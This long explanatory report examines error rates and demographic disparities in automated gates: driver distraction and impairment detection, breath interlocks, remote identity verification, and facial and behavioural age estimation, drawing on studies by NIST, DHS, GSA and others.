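Distraction warnings depend more on gaze than on eyelids. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, tested five published programs that estimate gaze directly from images. They trained all five on Gaze360, a collection with about 119,000 images of people they labeled Caucasian, 64,000 of Asians and 13,000 of Afro-Americans. They then tested the programs on other Gaze360 images and on a second collection, GazeCapture. The table gives the average error in degrees.

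| Program | Gaze360: Caucasian | Asian | Afro-American | GazeCapture: Caucasian | Asian | Afro-American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| MCGaze | 10.3 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 40.8 | 41.8 | 37.7 |
| L2CS-Net | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 19.7 |
| PureGaze | 10.7 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.6 |
| GazeTR | 10.2 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 19.5 | 16.6 | 20.0 |

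On Gaze360, every program was least accurate for Afro-Americans, with errors 0.8 to 1.5 degrees larger than for Caucasians. On GazeCapture, errors grew for everyone and some of the gaps reversed. GazeTR, for example, was less accurate for Asians than for Caucasians on Gaze360 but more accurate for Asians by 2.9 degrees on GazeCapture. A carmaker that tests its system on only one set of images could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which groups it serves badly.

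Rebalancing the training data gave mixed results. When Akgül and colleagues duplicated images from the smaller groups until all groups were equal in size, PureGaze's error for Afro-Americans on Gaze360 fell from 12.3 to 11.8 degrees, but CrossGaze's rose from 10.7 to 11.5. Both are research programs, so the figures don't describe the systems in cars on sale. The study measured the size of each error but not its direction, which determines whether a car gives false warnings (because it reads the driver's gaze as too low) or misses real distraction (because it reads the gaze as too high).

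### The European distraction warning

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new vehicle models since July 2024. The requirement has applied to all new cars and vans since July 7, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require a car traveling at 50 km/h or more to warn a driver whose gaze has stayed for 3.5 seconds in a zone that begins 30 degrees below eye level, where the driver's lap is. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 49 meters in that time. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Manufacturers may add up to 1.5 seconds in conditions that make the driver harder to monitor, so the warning comes later in some doubtful cases.

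The warning is a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. The rule does not require the car to slow down or stop, and the driver can switch the warning off until the next time the car starts. If the camera can't make out enough of the driver's face, the check fails open. The maker has to inform the driver of this limitation, but the rule does not restrict driving.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) requires makers to design the system to "minimise the system error rate (false positive) under real driving conditions", but sets no maximum rate. Makers must also give the approval authority evidence from repeated tests with human drivers, including the number and demographics of the participants and the criteria for choosing them. The evidence must show that the system works for "a representative part of the driving population in the Union". Makers must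 also describe the system's limitations and explain how it can be adjusted in a car adapted for a driver with special needs. According to the regulation, the performance requirements were set at an attainable level because drivers vary widely and the technology is still immature.

The official spot check is much narrower. It requires only one test driver, whose eyes must be close to a standard position. Unless the maker chooses otherwise, this driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair. The driver stares at places such as a knee, the glove box and the gear shifter, and the car fails if, after retests, it still doesn't detect the driver looking at one of them. The test does not count false warnings. The system must first classify the driver as attentive for at least a minute, so a car that constantly warned this driver could not complete the test. But a car that constantly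 warned drivers with narrow eyes could pass, unless the maker's own evidence revealed the problem.

The rule allows the system up to a minute of driving to calibrate. It also forbids the system from identifying the driver, so the car can't recognize a returning driver's face and reuse an earlier baseline. The European Commission intends to adopt further requirements by July 2027, and its list of topics includes "distraction avoidance by technical means", which might go beyond a warning.

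### The American plan to stop the car

Section 24220 of the US infrastructure law of November 2021 directs the transportation secretary to require technology in new passenger vehicles that can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects an impaired driver. The technology may judge the person's driving, measure whether their blood alcohol has reached the legal limit, or do both. It must work passively, without the driver doing anything to take a test. "Prevent" could mean that the car won't start, while "limit" could allow milder measures, such as a lower top speed.

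The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the standard, with a possible extension of up to three years. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had not issued it as of October 24, 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a critical column on the conservative site Blaze Media. The agency had given Congress its reasons that February in *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (NHTSA, 2026). Its reviews had found no product on sale that detects alcohol impairment both passively and accurately. Most cameras in cars look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden sickness. The breath and touch sensors that the agency has been developing with carmakers since 2008 are not ready for cars sold to the public.

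Testing is another obstacle because US law requires a safety standard to come with an objective test, so that a maker can know in advance whether a car will pass. NHTSA has built a prototype that imitates the breath of an impaired person, but no production car has a suitable sensor to try it on. The agency also has to decide what a car should do when it detects impairment. Keeping a parked car from moving is probably effective, but stopping a moving car in its lane could cause a crash.

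Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warns in its report that even 99.9 percent accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes, counting both sober drivers stopped and impaired drivers missed. The report shows no calculation, and the range looks too low. An error rate of 0.1 percent over 227 billion trips would produce about 227 million mistakes a year, or about 620,000 a day.

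Nearly all errors made by impairment-detection technology would be false rejections, because impaired trips are rare. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, roughly one for every 1,800 trips. If the technology were right on 99.9 percent of both sober and impaired trips, it would miss about 127,000 impaired trips a year and stop about 227 million sober ones, nearly two for every impaired trip it stopped. To bring false rejections down to one million a year, it would have to be right on 99.9996 percent of sober trips.

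The average error rate also doesn't show which drivers are refused. A rate of 0.1 percent could mean that every sober driver is refused once in a thousand trips, which most people could tolerate, or that one sober driver in a thousand is refused on every trip, for instance because their eyelids droop. In 2024 the agency asked the public whether certain eye conditions, or groups such as older drivers, might lead to more false positives. *Comments on advanced impaired driving prevention technology*, from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), left the question to medical experts. The 2026 report to Congress gives no error rates for separate groups.

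Supporters of the mandate stress the lives that could be lost by waiting. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 grams per deciliter, about 30 percent of all traffic deaths. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), a campaign group, argues that the technology already exists. MADD's fact sheet *HALT Drunk Driving Law* cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year once every car had it. The fact sheet also lists suppliers, including Smart Eye, whose alcohol detection is due to appear in two Japanese models in 2028, but gives no error rates for any of their systems.

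A year before the agency's report, MADD (2025) called false positives "solvable", suggested phasing in the technology so that drivers could gain confidence in it, and objected to "using perfection as an excuse for delay". In a later statement, MADD (2026) insisted that the law affects only people who drive while illegally drunk or high. That describes the law's purpose, but it would be true in practice only if the technology never mistook a sober driver for an impaired one.

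The two sides' figures together give a rough measure of the tradeoff. If the technology stopped 227 million sober trips a year and saved 10,000 lives, it would make about 23,000 false rejections for each life saved. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what a rejection involves, since repeating a test takes a minute, while a car that won't start may keep an injured person from reaching a hospital.

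Congress has so far kept the mandate. The House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to block it, as NOLN's *Effort to Block Impaired-Driving Tech Fails* (2026) reported. Safety ratings may also bring the technology into cars before there is a federal standard. According to MADD, Euro NCAP, which rates new-car safety in Europe, was to start awarding points for impairment detection in mid-2026, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to add it to the criteria for its top award.

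### Breath interlocks and weak lungs

Alcohol interlocks already stop cars from starting, mostly cars owned by people convicted of drunk driving. The devices prevent a great deal of drunk driving (MADD, *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006*, 2026). But some people can't blow long or hard enough to give a sample, so the interlock fails closed on them even when they are sober.

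The best figures on this problem come from police breath analyzers, which also need a minimum amount of air. *Can all healthy adults use the current evidential breath alcohol analysers?* (Ives, Sbaffi and Bath, 2023) estimated how many people could not operate the machines in British police stations, using lung measurements from 281,210 volunteers who had no lung disease and did not smoke daily. A person counted as unable to use the machines if they breathed out less than 1.5 liters in the first second and no more than 60 percent of what was normal for their age, sex and height. In an earlier study of 259 people, these two criteria picked out all nine who failed a real test and only one who passed.

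| Group | Men unable to give a sample | Women unable to give a sample |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 0.54% | 1.64% |
| In their 40s | 0.16% | 0.65% |
| In their 70s | 1.63% | 3.83% |
| Shortest 2 percent | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Daily smokers (counted separately) | 1.15% | 3.12% |

Among the shortest women aged 70 and over, the share was almost one in ten. Ives and colleagues inferred these rates from lung tests rather than from police breath tests. All the volunteers were white. The researchers regard the figures as minimums because their criteria were strict.

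Older studies that used real machines were small, but some found high failure rates. Ives and colleagues describe two from the early 1990s, in which 29 of 51 people with breathing disorders and 13 of 48 short people could not give a proper sample. In 1997 a research program set up by the maker of a newer machine tested 97 people, including 40 "normal" participants, and concluded that the machine was suitable for general use. The only people who failed were two hospital outpatients. But if healthy people fail at the 2023 study's overall rate of 1.13 percent, a sample of 40 has a 63 percent chance of including no one who fails.

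Police may treat a failed attempt to give a breath sample as a refusal. Britain prosecutes about 4,000 people a year for failing to provide a sample, although the law lets officers take a different kind if the machine is not practicable for that person. Olson's *Small samples, big problems* describes seven Americans who were charged with refusal after several attempts on a machine that required 1.5 liters. Their best breaths ranged from 0.70 liters, from a 78-year-old woman, to 1.43 liters. A 29-year-old woman's best was 1.37 liters. Olson picked these cases from work as a paid consultant, so they don't show how often this happens.

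Four of the seven may have blown enough, because they came within 0.15 liters of the minimum, the measurement error that the machine's calibration allowed. Olson recounts that a programming error caused an older machine in Minnesota to reject samples that met its minimum. The state agency in charge received a correction in 2007 but had not installed it by 2011, when defense lawyers discovered the fault. In Minnesota, refusing a test carries the same penalty as having more than twice the legal limit of alcohol.

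Interlock makers offer some help to drivers who struggle to give the required breath sample. LifeSafer's *I Have An Ignition Interlock* advises customers with a bad cold to blow a little harder, but treats asthma as a more serious difficulty. Intoxalock says that people with reduced lung capacity can use its devices and that it can adjust the required breath volume where a state allows it. A sober driver who can't reach even the lower volume needs a medical exemption from the interlock requirement, because trying again won't help.

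## Identity verification

A bank or benefits agency that signs people up online has to confirm that an identity document is genuine and belongs to the person who sent it. Many do this with a series of automated checks on a few photos. A genuine user has to pass every check, so the system can turn away many genuine users even if each check rejects only a few.

### From document to decision

The user photographs a driver's license or passport, then takes a selfie. Products differ in the order and number of their checks, but a typical product has six steps at which a genuine user can fail.

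| Step | What has to be true | Why a genuine user may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of the document | The whole card is in the picture and readable | Glare, blur or a cut-off edge; the user can't see the frame on the screen |
| Document check | The card looks genuine and has not expired | The software copes badly with that state's card design or that phone's camera |
| Selfie | The picture contains a face, centered and large enough | The software finds no face |
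| Image-quality check | The face is sharp, well lit and turned to the camera, with open eyes | A dim room; an eye that never opens fully |
| Liveness check | The picture shows a living person, not a printout, a screen or a mask | Poor light; a blink or head turn that the user can't make |
| Face comparison | The selfie and the document show the same person | A poor or old document photo; aging or injury |

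The image-quality check exists because face matchers work reliably only within a "capture envelope", as Grother (2026) calls it in *Face Recognition*. Grother, who works at the American standards agency NIST, puts the limit at about 5 degrees for turning or nodding the head. A well-designed app tells users outside the envelope what to change, but someone whose eyelid droops permanently gets the same instruction every time.

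Liveness checks are either active or passive. An active check requires a movement, such as the blink that Pragya Prasun could not make. A passive check analyzes an ordinary picture or video, so nobody fails it for being unable to move, but a user who does fail may not know why.

Suppose a product has five steps, each of which independently rejects 3 percent of genuine users. Only 86 percent (0.97⁵) pass all five, so the product rejects 14 percent, although the supplier of each component can truthfully advertise that it accepts 97 percent. If members of a minority have a 6 percent chance of failing at each step, the product rejects 27 percent of them, and a gap of 3 percentage points per step becomes a gap of more than 12 points overall.

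In real systems, the same person often fails several steps, because a problem such as a dark room can spoil both the quality check and the liveness check. The system therefore rejects fewer people in total than it would if the steps were independent. In the extreme case, the same 3 percent of users fail every step and everyone else gets through. Fixing only one step would not help those users.

### The General Services Administration study

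The US General Services Administration (GSA), whose Login.gov service lets people sign in to federal websites, tested five complete commercial products on volunteers from the public. It recruited them between August 2023 and April 2024 through local outreach, social media and survey panels. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the results for the 3,991 people who completed the test. Each participant photographed an ID and took a selfie for every product, in random order, using their own phone in their own surroundings. A rejection counted as an error whichever step caused it.

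The researchers gave the products code names. They called a product inequitable if its false rejection rate for any group defined by race, sex, age or skin tone fell outside a margin around the product's average.

| Product | False rejections | Margin (percentage points) | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ± 4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ± 7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ± 4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander users, rejected less often |
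| Dingo | 15.8% | ± 5.5 | Black users and users with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ± 8.2 | None |

Only Dingo clearly rejected a minority group more often than average. Wombat rejected one less often than average. Hedgehog's rejection rates for all groups were within the margin, but it rejected more than half of all genuine users.

"None" in the table is weaker evidence of equity than it looks. The researchers calculated the margins by repeatedly resampling the participants, and the margins were wide for small groups. Badger could have rejected 22 percent of one group, against an average of 14.3 percent, without being found inequitable. Only 576 participants had skin in the darkest category. Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all rejected them at rates close to the upper limit, which the researchers mention but rightly do not treat as proof of inequity.

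The results exclude people who gave up midway, for technical or personal reasons. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may therefore be too low, since those who left may have been less comfortable with the technology. If 500 people had left because Marmot's camera step never worked for them, for example, counting them as false rejections would raise Marmot's false rejection rate from 10.5 to about 20 percent.

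Another feature of the design instead makes the failure rate higher than it would be in a real application. Participants never learned whether they had passed, so those who failed did not know to try again. In a real application, a second attempt in better light would let some of them pass. Retrying would help less if the person's face, document or phone had caused the failure.

Fatima and colleagues defend even a 10 percent error rate, arguing that an office visit is less convenient and that a check asking only for a name, birth date and Social Security number is easier for fraudsters to pass. They suggest that products could reject fewer people by checking documents against official records, such as those of the agencies that issue driver's licenses.

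Finding a disparity doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it before launch. The British Home Office deployed its passport photo checker, an image-quality check like those in the third and fourth steps, despite known differences in how well it worked for people with different skin tones.

### Which steps fail

The GSA data are more than two and a half years old, and they do not show at which step people were rejected. In *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, GSA promised that results due in 2025 would examine that question and whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better. Fatima and colleagues left the causes of rejection to future work.

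Tests by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) provide part of the answer because they examine each step separately. In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, DHS set separate limits for false rejections and for missed harms, such as accepting forged cards. The trade publication Biometric Update covered the three rounds in *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* and *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

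| Step | Systems tested | Within the limit for false rejections | Within the limit for missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Passive liveness check | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Active liveness check | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Face comparison | 16 | At least 10 | At least 10 |

Document checks did worst, and only one of the seven stayed within both limits. One system rejected 0.6 percent of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8 percent of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97 percent of genuine IDs and still accepted over 10 percent of the fakes, so a high rejection rate does not show that a check is secure. The IDs came only from Maryland and California, and the results may not hold for the rest of the country. In an earlier DHS test of 12 document checks, performance varied with the issuing state and the phone, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD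 biometrics assessment*. DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10 percent, advice that NIST has since built into its identity guidelines, but a document check could meet that recommendation and still reject nearly one genuine user in ten.

Face comparison did best. That round had 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Still, three of the 16 systems failed to match more than half of genuine pairs. A scientist at a DHS contractor thought the cause might be faulty settings or trouble processing the images. Some systems failed before comparing any faces because they could not extract the portrait from the photographed ID. Such failures were rare in every group for most vendors, but for a couple the rate differed between groups.

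DHS found that some active liveness checks made more errors with older users, according to Paravision, a vendor whose passive check did well in the rally.

A 2025 DHS analysis covered 3,024 combinations of a liveness check, a face matcher and a document check. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that the median combination accepted only 46 percent of genuine users, and that fewer than 1 percent met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC is a contractor that runs such tests for DHS and sells testing to others, so it has an interest in showing that products need testing. But Arun Vemury, who directs the department's biometric center, also described poor results, saying that only 5 percent of the combinations verified at least 90 percent of legitimate users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification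 challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

These results look much worse than GSA's, where four of the five products accepted at least 84 percent, but the two tests measured different things. GSA bought products that companies had built to work as a whole, while the DHS test had so many combinations that it must have paired components regardless of whether anyone sells them together. The 46 percent therefore shows how badly carelessly chosen components can perform, not what a typical customer faces. More than half of the face matchers in the evaluation accepted over 99 percent of genuine users, so the other two components probably caused most of the losses. DHS kept the error rates of the document checks secret to avoid helping fraudsters, but Vemury called them "quite large".

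### A dark room and a different phone

Liveness checks that work well in a laboratory can fail in people's homes. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive checks in September 2024 with 634 paid volunteers, using an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. The vendors had tuned their systems to reject 1 percent of genuine users.

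About half of the volunteers took pictures in bright office light and again in near darkness, while a staff member guided them and reviewed each photo. All of the volunteers also took a selfie in bright light without help, as most people would at home, using an app that captured the photo automatically. If a system returned no answer, the researchers assumed that the gate fails closed and counted this as a rejection, a rule they call "failure is suspicious".

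| Setting | Systems that rejected under 3% on every phone | Average false rejections | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff help | 7 of 9 | 4% | 0% |
| Office-level light, automatic app | 4 of 9 | 8% | 2% |
| Near darkness, staff help | 1 of 9 | 14% | 4% |

The averages are well above the medians because a few systems did very badly. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in near darkness it rejected 66 percent of genuine users on the iPhone, 38 percent on the Pixel and 4 percent on the Galaxy. A bank that tried this product in a well-lit office would not have seen the problem. The choice of phone mattered almost as much as the choice of vendor. All three phones were popular recent models, so the study does not show how people with cheap or old phones would fare.

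Howard and colleagues measured the volunteers' skin tone with a color meter but published the errors by phone and setting, not by group. Near darkness may well have affected volunteers with darker skin more, because low light spoils pictures of dark skin sooner, but readers can't check this from the published figures.

### Why a good face matcher is not enough

Companies often promote identity checks by citing the accuracy of their face matcher. Paravision reports that its matcher missed fewer than 0.08 percent of pairs of photos of the same person in the DHS rally. NIST, which tests face matchers, has documented a decade of rapid progress. In one of Grother's examples, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. An operator that never updates its software therefore keeps rejecting people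 just because they have aged.

According to NIST, false rejections depend strongly on photo quality. But false matches, in which the software mistakes two people for one, also occur with perfect photos, mainly because some faces look alike. A group has more false matches if its members generally get higher similarity scores, perhaps because the training data included too few of them.

False match rates can differ widely between groups. Grother shows that one algorithm, at a single threshold, wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of different young men from Poland but about 1 in 1,550 pairs from Ghana. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that a gate uses one threshold for everyone because it usually cannot adjust to the person in the photo. False matches let impostors in rather than shut genuine users out. But an operator who raises the threshold to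 protect Ghanaian customers from impersonation will wrongly reject more customers from everywhere.

NIST publishes each algorithm's highest and lowest false rejection rates among regions of birth, and the ratio between them, in a table last updated in March 2025. The test compares photos from airport immigration desks with high-quality portraits, at a threshold that lets through one impostor in 100,000. It can reveal whether an algorithm wrongly rejects travelers from one region more often than those from another. But it doesn't test photos taken on a phone at home, and region of birth is only a rough guide to skin tone and doesn't indicate disability.

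The face matcher is also only one step in identity verification. Three of the five products in the GSA study used face matchers that NIST had tested, yet even the best product rejected one genuine user in ten. Suppose a document check accepts 90 percent of genuine users, a liveness check 95 percent and a face matcher 99.5 percent. If their errors are independent, the product rejects 14.9 percent of genuine users. A perfect matcher would lower that only to 14.5 percent.

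Grother reports that the best matchers still fail on very poor pictures, aging over many years, children's faces and injury. Picture quality depends on cameras and lighting, but tests rarely include people with injuries as a group.

### Faces outside the usual categories

Tables of error rates by race, sex and age have no row for people with facial paralysis, burns or large birthmarks. Face Equality International estimates that 72 million people worldwide have a facial difference, slightly under 1 percent of the population. At that rate, the GSA study would have included about 35 of them, too few to calculate a reliable error rate even if somebody had recorded which participants they were.

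In the group's own 2024 survey of such people, 14 percent of those who had tried to use a secure banking app or something similar reported that the face check never worked for them, 33 percent that it worked only occasionally or sometimes, and 21 percent that it worked every time. For automated passport gates at borders, 27 percent reported that they always worked and 12 percent that they never did.

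The survey had only 60 respondents, so 14 percent is at most about eight people. Face Equality International recruited them through its own social media channels and those of its members and activists, and people who had struggled with the technology may have been more likely to answer. The survey also had no comparison group, although bank apps and passport gates fail for people with ordinary faces too. Several respondents were unsure whether their face had caused the trouble. The survey shows that the problem exists and what harm it can do, but not how common it is.

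Some respondents faced serious consequences. One had a job offer that depended on a criminal record check, but the apps for submitting identification did not accept the respondent's face as real. Another could not register with an online medical service because the software failed to match the face to the ID, and could not find a person to ask. A third was locked out of a bank account until the bank got its head office to disable the face check.

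Fifty-eight percent of the respondents felt that their condition affected how their face moved or showed emotion. Bad experiences seemed more common among these people, which would be consistent with trouble passing liveness checks that require a blink, but Face Equality International considers its data too limited to confirm this. It also found that people who rated their difference as barely visible sometimes had trouble, so an operator can't assume that only people with the most visible differences need another way to verify their identity.

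### When the user cannot see the screen

Blind people can fail identity verification even when their faces are ordinary, because the process is designed for people who can see the camera image. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma, 2026) draws on 219 Reddit posts and interviews with 16 blind and low-vision people (13 elsewhere in the paper), most of whom used US government services such as Social Security.

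Photographing an ID was a common obstacle. One woman repeatedly uploaded pictures of hers, but every one failed the automated quality check. The website gave no error message that her screen reader could read and offered no other way to verify her identity, so she lost access to her benefit letters and notifications. One man's workaround was to steady the camera by holding it at elbow height, then run the picture through text-recognition software to confirm that he had photographed the correct side of the card.

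Blind users need guidance that does not depend on sight, which better training data would not provide. Biometric Update's *AI fraud crackdown risks locking blind users out of biometric identity systems* reports that participants found Apple's Face ID usable because it guides people with sound or vibration, but that the visually guided face check of ID.me, a company that verifies identities for government agencies, was effectively inaccessible.

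The study describes in detail how an inaccessible identity check can make people less secure. Some participants had to give a sighted helper their personal information. One described dictating her Social Security number aloud in a government office because she could not see the terminal's screen. The study can't show how often blind people fail such checks, because it is small, has no sighted comparison group, and includes some Reddit complaints about problems that sighted people share, such as endless login loops.

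Many people relied on the telephone to verify their identity with the Social Security Administration. In early 2025 the agency ended phone checks for many services and told people to verify themselves online or at an office, while it was closing offices. In 35 states, more than a tenth of older people would have to travel over 45 miles to reach an office. After protests, the agency exempted applicants for disability benefits, Supplemental Security Income and Medicare from having to appear in person.

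### The case for strict checks

Grother points out that an impostor can copy a picture of someone's face from social media or a company website, whereas a usable picture of their fingerprint or iris is much harder to get. Comparing faces therefore proves little unless the gate also confirms that a living person is in front of the camera. Deepfakes, realistic AI-made images or videos of a person, make that harder to confirm. An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a fake video directly into the app, leaving no mask or printout to detect.

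The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2023 that fraud had cost unemployment programs up to $135 billion during the pandemic, and that identity fraud was a major factor. Biometric Update says that a good part of the loss arose because Congress did not at first require documents from some applicants, such as the self-employed. The losses are therefore a strong reason to check identity, but less of a reason to make an existing check stricter.

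Figures for deepfakes are less solid. Oommen and Sharma cite a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte that AI-enabled fraud in the United States could reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The forecast includes scams that no selfie check would stop. One interviewee's neighbor lost $15,000 to a caller who used an AI-generated voice. Although strict checks excluded them, blind participants in the study supported stronger defenses, including liveness checks, as long as they could use them. Several had been victims of data breaches or knew someone whose identity had been stolen.

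Counting every rejection as a prevented fraud, though, overstates how much fraud a gate stops. Suppose 1 percent of applicants are impostors and a gate catches them all, but also rejects 10.5 percent of genuine users, the rate for the best product in the GSA study. Of every 1,000 applicants, it rejects 10 impostors and about 104 genuine people. Impostors would have to make up nearly a tenth of all applicants to account for half of the rejections. Vemury warns that difficult checks also lead some legitimate users to give up, and an operator may then mistake their absence for prevented fraud.

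False rejections can weaken security. Since nearly all users are genuine, a liveness check that fails in dim light draws many complaints, and Howard and colleagues expect operators to respond by loosening its threshold. The looser threshold also applies in good light, where the original worked well, and lets more attacks through. A check that works in dim light doesn't need this adjustment. One of the nine systems they tested never rejected more than 2 percent of genuine users in any setting, although the study did not measure how many attacks it missed. In the 2025 rally, where DHS measured both errors, Paravision's passive check rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine users and missed 1.7 percent of attacks. An operator who wants fewer of both errors may therefore do better by changing suppliers than by adjusting the threshold.

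## Age checks

Many people don't want to send a website an identity document to prove their age, and some don't have one, so online services often estimate a user's age from a photo of their face or from how they use their account. Either method can be wrong, and services usually treat people they are unsure about as minors.

### Two ways to guess an age

Facial age estimation starts with a selfie. Software finds the face, often checks that it belongs to a living person, and passes the picture to a model trained on photos of people whose ages were known. The model estimates an age, such as 23.4, and the service compares it with a threshold. The method does not require the service to keep the photo or know the person's name.

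Age inference looks for patterns in how somebody uses an account, so it needs no picture. Google has used this method since July 2025 to turn off personalized advertising for American accounts that probably belong to minors, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

OpenAI uses age inference for ChatGPT. When it doubts a user's age or has too little information, its rule is to "take the safer route and default to the under-18 experience" (OpenAI, *Building towards age prediction*, 2025). It began the rollout on January 20, 2026. The signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and the age the user stated (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026), as well as the general topics the user talks about (OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*). The prediction can override a birth date the user gave at sign-up, and it can change later, so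 an adult may lose the adult version after using it for some time.

The teen version restricts graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes risky challenges or unhealthy dieting. The account stays active, and the user can still study, write and ask questions. An adult placed in the teen version by mistake is falsely rejected, but only from part of the service.

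To get the adult version back, the user sends a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company. In January OpenAI promised that misclassified adults would "always" have a quick way to do this. But according to its help page, some accounts may not have the option, although adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify their age at any time.

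Soon after the rollout, adults complained online that they were stuck in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about teenage topics might trigger the mistake, even for paying subscribers. One user threatened to delete their account rather than send a selfie. These complaints show that the error happens but don't measure how often.

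OpenAI's announcements and help page give no error rate. The only figure to emerge comes from a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by The Decoder, that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12 percent of cases. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million young people. The share of adults it mistakes for minors is unknown, but if ChatGPT had 800 million adult users, each percentage point would put 8 million of them in the teen version.

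### How far off the estimates are

Much more is known about facial age estimation, because NIST tests it on about eleven million photos from visa applications, police stations, border crossings and immigration offices. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the tests, and by August 2025 it covered 33 algorithms.

The usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated age and the true one:

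Mean absolute error = sum of |estimated age − true age| / number of photos

If software estimates the ages of three 20-year-olds as 17, 20 and 24, its errors are 3, 0 and 4 years, and its mean absolute error is 2.3 years. For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration office photos, the algorithms' mean absolute errors ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years.

Like the gaze-error figures for driver monitoring, this measure ignores the direction of the error. Software that overestimates everyone's age by three years would let minors into an adult website, and software that underestimates it by three years would turn adults away, but both would score 3.0. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore consider the measure unsuitable for judging a gate.

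NIST also ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. His pose hardly changed, but the estimates jumped from day to day. The first six algorithms tested also overestimated his age by about five years almost every time. A retry may correct the day-to-day errors, but an adult whose age the algorithms consistently underestimate by five years may be refused by one website after another.

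### The Challenge-T buffer

To allow for these errors, a website with an age limit of 18 typically lets people straight in only if the software estimates that they are 25 or older. Everyone else has to prove their age in another way. NIST calls this a Challenge-T policy, where T is the challenge age.

A higher T lets fewer minors through but challenges more adults. The table compares an algorithm that the British company Yoti submitted in 2023 with one that Regula Forensics submitted in July 2025, both tested on immigration office photos.

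| Challenge age (T) | Yoti 2023: minors passed | Yoti 2023: adults challenged | Regula 2025: minors passed | Regula 2025: adults challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 6.9% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| 25 | 2.9% | 8.2% | 0.3% | 12.6% |
| 28 | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 19.0% |
| 31 | 0.3% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

With the Yoti algorithm, raising the threshold T from 25 to 31 cuts the share of minors who pass from 2.9 to 0.3 percent and raises the share of adults challenged from 8.2 to 19.9 percent. If 900 of a site's 1,000 visitors are adults, the higher threshold stops two or three more minors and challenges 105 more adults, or about 40 for each minor. The Regula algorithm passes 0.3 percent of minors with T at 25, and challenges 12.6 percent of adults. A site using the older Yoti algorithm could therefore protect minors just as well by switching to Regula as by raising the threshold, and would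 challenge fewer adults.

Both rates depend on assumptions about who visits. For minors, the researchers assumed that 60 percent of 17-year-olds but only 1.1 percent of 13-year-olds would try to get in. They offer this assumption as an illustration that analysts should replace with local evidence. For adults, they weighted every age from 18 to 71 equally.

Weighting all ages equally obscures how much the buffer affects young adults. At T = 25, even a perfect estimator would challenge everyone aged 18 to 24, which is 7 of the 54 ages, or 13 percent. At T = 31, the share would be 24 percent. Most of these false rejections therefore come from the buffer, and more accurate software can't remove them. If a site's adult users were spread evenly across ages 18 to 30, a perfect estimator at T = 25 would challenge 54 percent of them. The Yoti algorithm challenges fewer adults than a perfect estimator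 would, but only because it overestimates the age of many young adults, an error that also lets minors through.

Hanaoka and colleagues count 18-year-olds who are asked for proof of age as inconvenienced, because the buffer exists only to make up for imperfect technology. They reject the argument that people that age should expect to be asked.

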